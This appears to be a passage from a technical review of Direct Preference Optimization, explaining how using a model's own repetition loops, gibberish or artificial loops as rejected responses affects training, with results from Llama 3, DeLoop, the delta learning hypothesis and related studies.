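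Fine-tuning for longer before DPO made the rejected responses less likely and the distribution more peaked, and the probabilities then fell faster, which fits the theory. Ren and Sutherland's remedy tests the theory more directly. They first fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable, and then ran DPO as usual. The other responses' probabilities fell more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT picked this model's answers over those of the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Before DPO, both had picked the ordinary model's answers slightly more often.

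The researchers removed degenerate answers before the judges compared the rest, so these figures don't show whether the remedy prevented any. Despite squeezing, answers from the model after four passes of ordinary DPO still beat those from the model before DPO in 67% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 64% according to Claude.

Fine-tuning on rejected responses before DPO looks risky when those responses are degenerate. Ren and Sutherland justify it on the grounds that the rejected responses in their data were reasonable answers. If the rejected responses were loops, the extra fine-tuning would teach the generator to loop and leave DPO to undo this. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning substantially changes the internal states associated with repetition, while reward-based training mostly changes how often the model enters them. DPO might therefore suppress the looping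 learned in fine-tuning without removing the underlying tendency.

### Loops and gibberish as rejected responses

If this account is right, a model's own loops are useful rejected responses. The model assigns a high probability to the tokens that start and continue them, so lowering that probability raises the probability of the alternatives, as in the last row of the table.

In artificial gibberish, by contrast, nearly every token is improbable and receives almost the full push. DPO's weight does not prevent this at the start of training. It depends on how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's, so it begins at one half for every pair, however unlikely the rejected text already is. The first token of the gibberish directly follows the prompt, so squeezing there affects the opening of ordinary answers. Later tokens follow other gibberish, so squeezing there affects normal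 writing only through shared parameters.

The generator may also learn very little from gibberish. If the gibberish's log-probability falls from −1,000 to −1,100 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin grows by 10 and the pair's weight drops below one in 10,000. Training on that pair then nearly stops, although the generator has learned only to avoid something it would never have written. The weight may still fall too slowly to prevent harm. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives" and argues that their gradient often stays large even when their loss is small.

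Artificial loops are an intermediate case. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes rejected responses that repeat text 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The developers took inputs that had caused real failures in a model that interprets code and wrote variants of them. They kept checking that the model repeated itself on the variants too, so the samples resemble a fault the model really has. Later copies in a loop are also easy for the model to predict, even if it didn't write the loop.

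No published experiment seems to compare using a generator's own repetitive loops as rejected responses in DPO with using gibberish. In image captioning, a scorer retrained on captions from real models guided a generator better than one retrained on artificially damaged captions, but that test varied the scorer's training data rather than the generator's.

The best evidence for using a model's own loops as rejected samples comes from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating an earlier tool call and getting the same result. The repeated call becomes the rejected response. The chosen response is the first later action in the same attempt that differs from that call and is not itself a repeat. In one task, an agent kept searching for an unvisited server and finding the same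 one until it marked that server as visited.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 such pairs and tested it on 300 other tasks, with older parts of its history summarised to save space.

| Training | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 |
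| DPO with loops rejected | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Training on ordinary preference pairs removed some loops, but training on pairs with loops as the rejected responses removed far more. This comparison comes close to the control that the experiments on looping text lacked. The two sets of pairs also differ in their chosen actions, however, so the rejected loops may not account for the whole difference.

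In the third column, the agent nearly stopped looping and used a third as many steps, but it solved only two or three more tasks out of 300, perhaps because a weak agent can stop repeating a useless action without knowing what to do instead. The larger Qwen3-32B gained more, with its success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%.

### Repetition at the end of Llama 3's answers

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta applied DPO to its Llama 3 models, some repeated text at the end of an answer and others stopped abruptly. The developers traced this to special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response.

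Their explanation is that these tokens occur in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. In an opening that both responses share, each word has the same context, so its terms cancel exactly. But the end token follows different text in each response, so the two pushes need not cancel. If the downward push is stronger, the model becomes less likely to stop and may repeat itself, and if the upward push is stronger, it may stop too soon.

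Meta made two changes. It left the formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, and it added the ordinary likelihood loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y_w)$$

The same reasoning suggests leaving the end token off artificial loops, or masking it, as Meta did. A real loop that runs to the token limit has no end token. If a developer writes a passage 16 times and then adds an end token, DPO penalises the model for stopping after the repetition, where it ought to stop.

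### How bad a rejected response should be

Researchers disagree about how large the gap between the two responses should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some recommend the strongest possible contrast and others the smallest possible difference. It derives an ideal instead. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and $\pi^*$ is the generator that developers want, the rejected responses should follow the distribution

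$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The rejected responses should stay surprisingly close to the reference model's output. If loops should become 1,000 times less likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, they should be only $1000^{0.1}$, or about two, times as common among the rejected responses as in the reference model's output, relative to text whose probability should not change. Gibberish that the reference model almost never writes should hardly appear among the rejected responses. This result assumes that training reaches its optimum, which rarely happens in real runs.

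*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled many responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, picked out seven levels of quality and tested all 21 pairings of these levels. Rejected responses worked best when they scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five samples is typically only 1.2 standard deviations below average, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below, so the worst of a very large batch scores too low. Choosing rejected responses by score also depends on having an accurate reward model.

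The chosen response does not need to be very good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses from weaker models. Imitating the better response in each pair lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The gain came from the difference between the two responses, which they call the delta.

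Geng and colleagues also applied this to the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an open chatbot. Its developers had used large models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with those of a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones with those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting 8-billion-parameter chatbot matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks.

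A smaller experiment shows how this kind of learning can go wrong. The researchers took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response, and trained it on responses with two or three.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitation of responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

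The model trained to prefer three headings to two turned almost every word into a heading. Both responses in each pair were normal, but DPO taught the model to add headings without teaching it a limit. Pairs that reject loops also teach a model to repeat itself less, and it could take this too far by ending answers early or avoiding words that an answer needs.

### Using the generator's own responses

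The most common remedy for these problems is to sample the preference pairs from the generator itself. Kutalev and Markoff compared three sources of ordinary preference pairs, labelled by humans or models, for their 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Wins against the original model | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other chatbots | 200,000 | 57% | Several |
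| Existing collections, filtered by perplexity | 380,000 | 64% | 2 of 10 |
| The model itself | 11,000 | 64% | None |

Training on the model's own responses worked as well as training on a filtered collection about 35 times larger. However, the researchers used different training settings for each source. They also kept only the pairs in the small set on which all three assessors agreed, so part of the advantage may come from cleaner labels.

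Displacement can still occur with on-policy data. Razin and colleagues' chatbots became less likely to refuse unsafe prompts after training on their own responses, because the two responses in most pairs were too similar. A loop and a complete answer usually differ much more than two refusals do.

Random on-policy samples have another limitation. If the rejected responses come from the current generator, the average push against them is zero, provided that every pair has the same weight:

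$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses sampled from the model being trained is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, because the gradients from the rejected samples nearly cancel out on average. If the rejected responses include only samples that loop, the gradients no longer cancel, and training pushes against loops in particular.

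### Likelihood terms and shorter training

An added likelihood term, like Meta's, raises the loss when the chosen response becomes less probable. In the example at the start, the DPO loss fell by 0.32 when the chosen response's log-probability dropped from −10 to −12. A likelihood term with a coefficient of 0.2, applied to the whole response, adds 0.40, so the total loss rises by 0.08.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but removing similar pairs raised the refusal rate further. The term protects only the chosen responses, so the rest of the distribution can still change. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured this in a run that used such a term. The implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho$, stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 for the chosen responses but fell to −14.2 for the rejected ones, so nearly the whole margin still came from making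 the rejected text less likely.

Newer methods directly weaken the push to make rejected responses less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces it once a rejected response has become very improbable, which should help with gibberish. It also warns that a large margin between preferred and rejected responses can be a bad sign, since a method that better preserves good text may end with a smaller one. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token in a rejected response its own weight. This could keep the many tokens that continue a loop from outweighing the one that started it, the same problem that single-token training addresses.

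Displacement and squeezing build up over many steps, so stopping early limits both, but no single stopping point suits every pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* observes that pairs with similar responses can reach a degenerate solution while more distinct pairs still need training. Stopping too soon may also lose part of the benefit of training against rejected responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that pushing against rejected responses mainly restrained the model early in training and only later helped shape its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.
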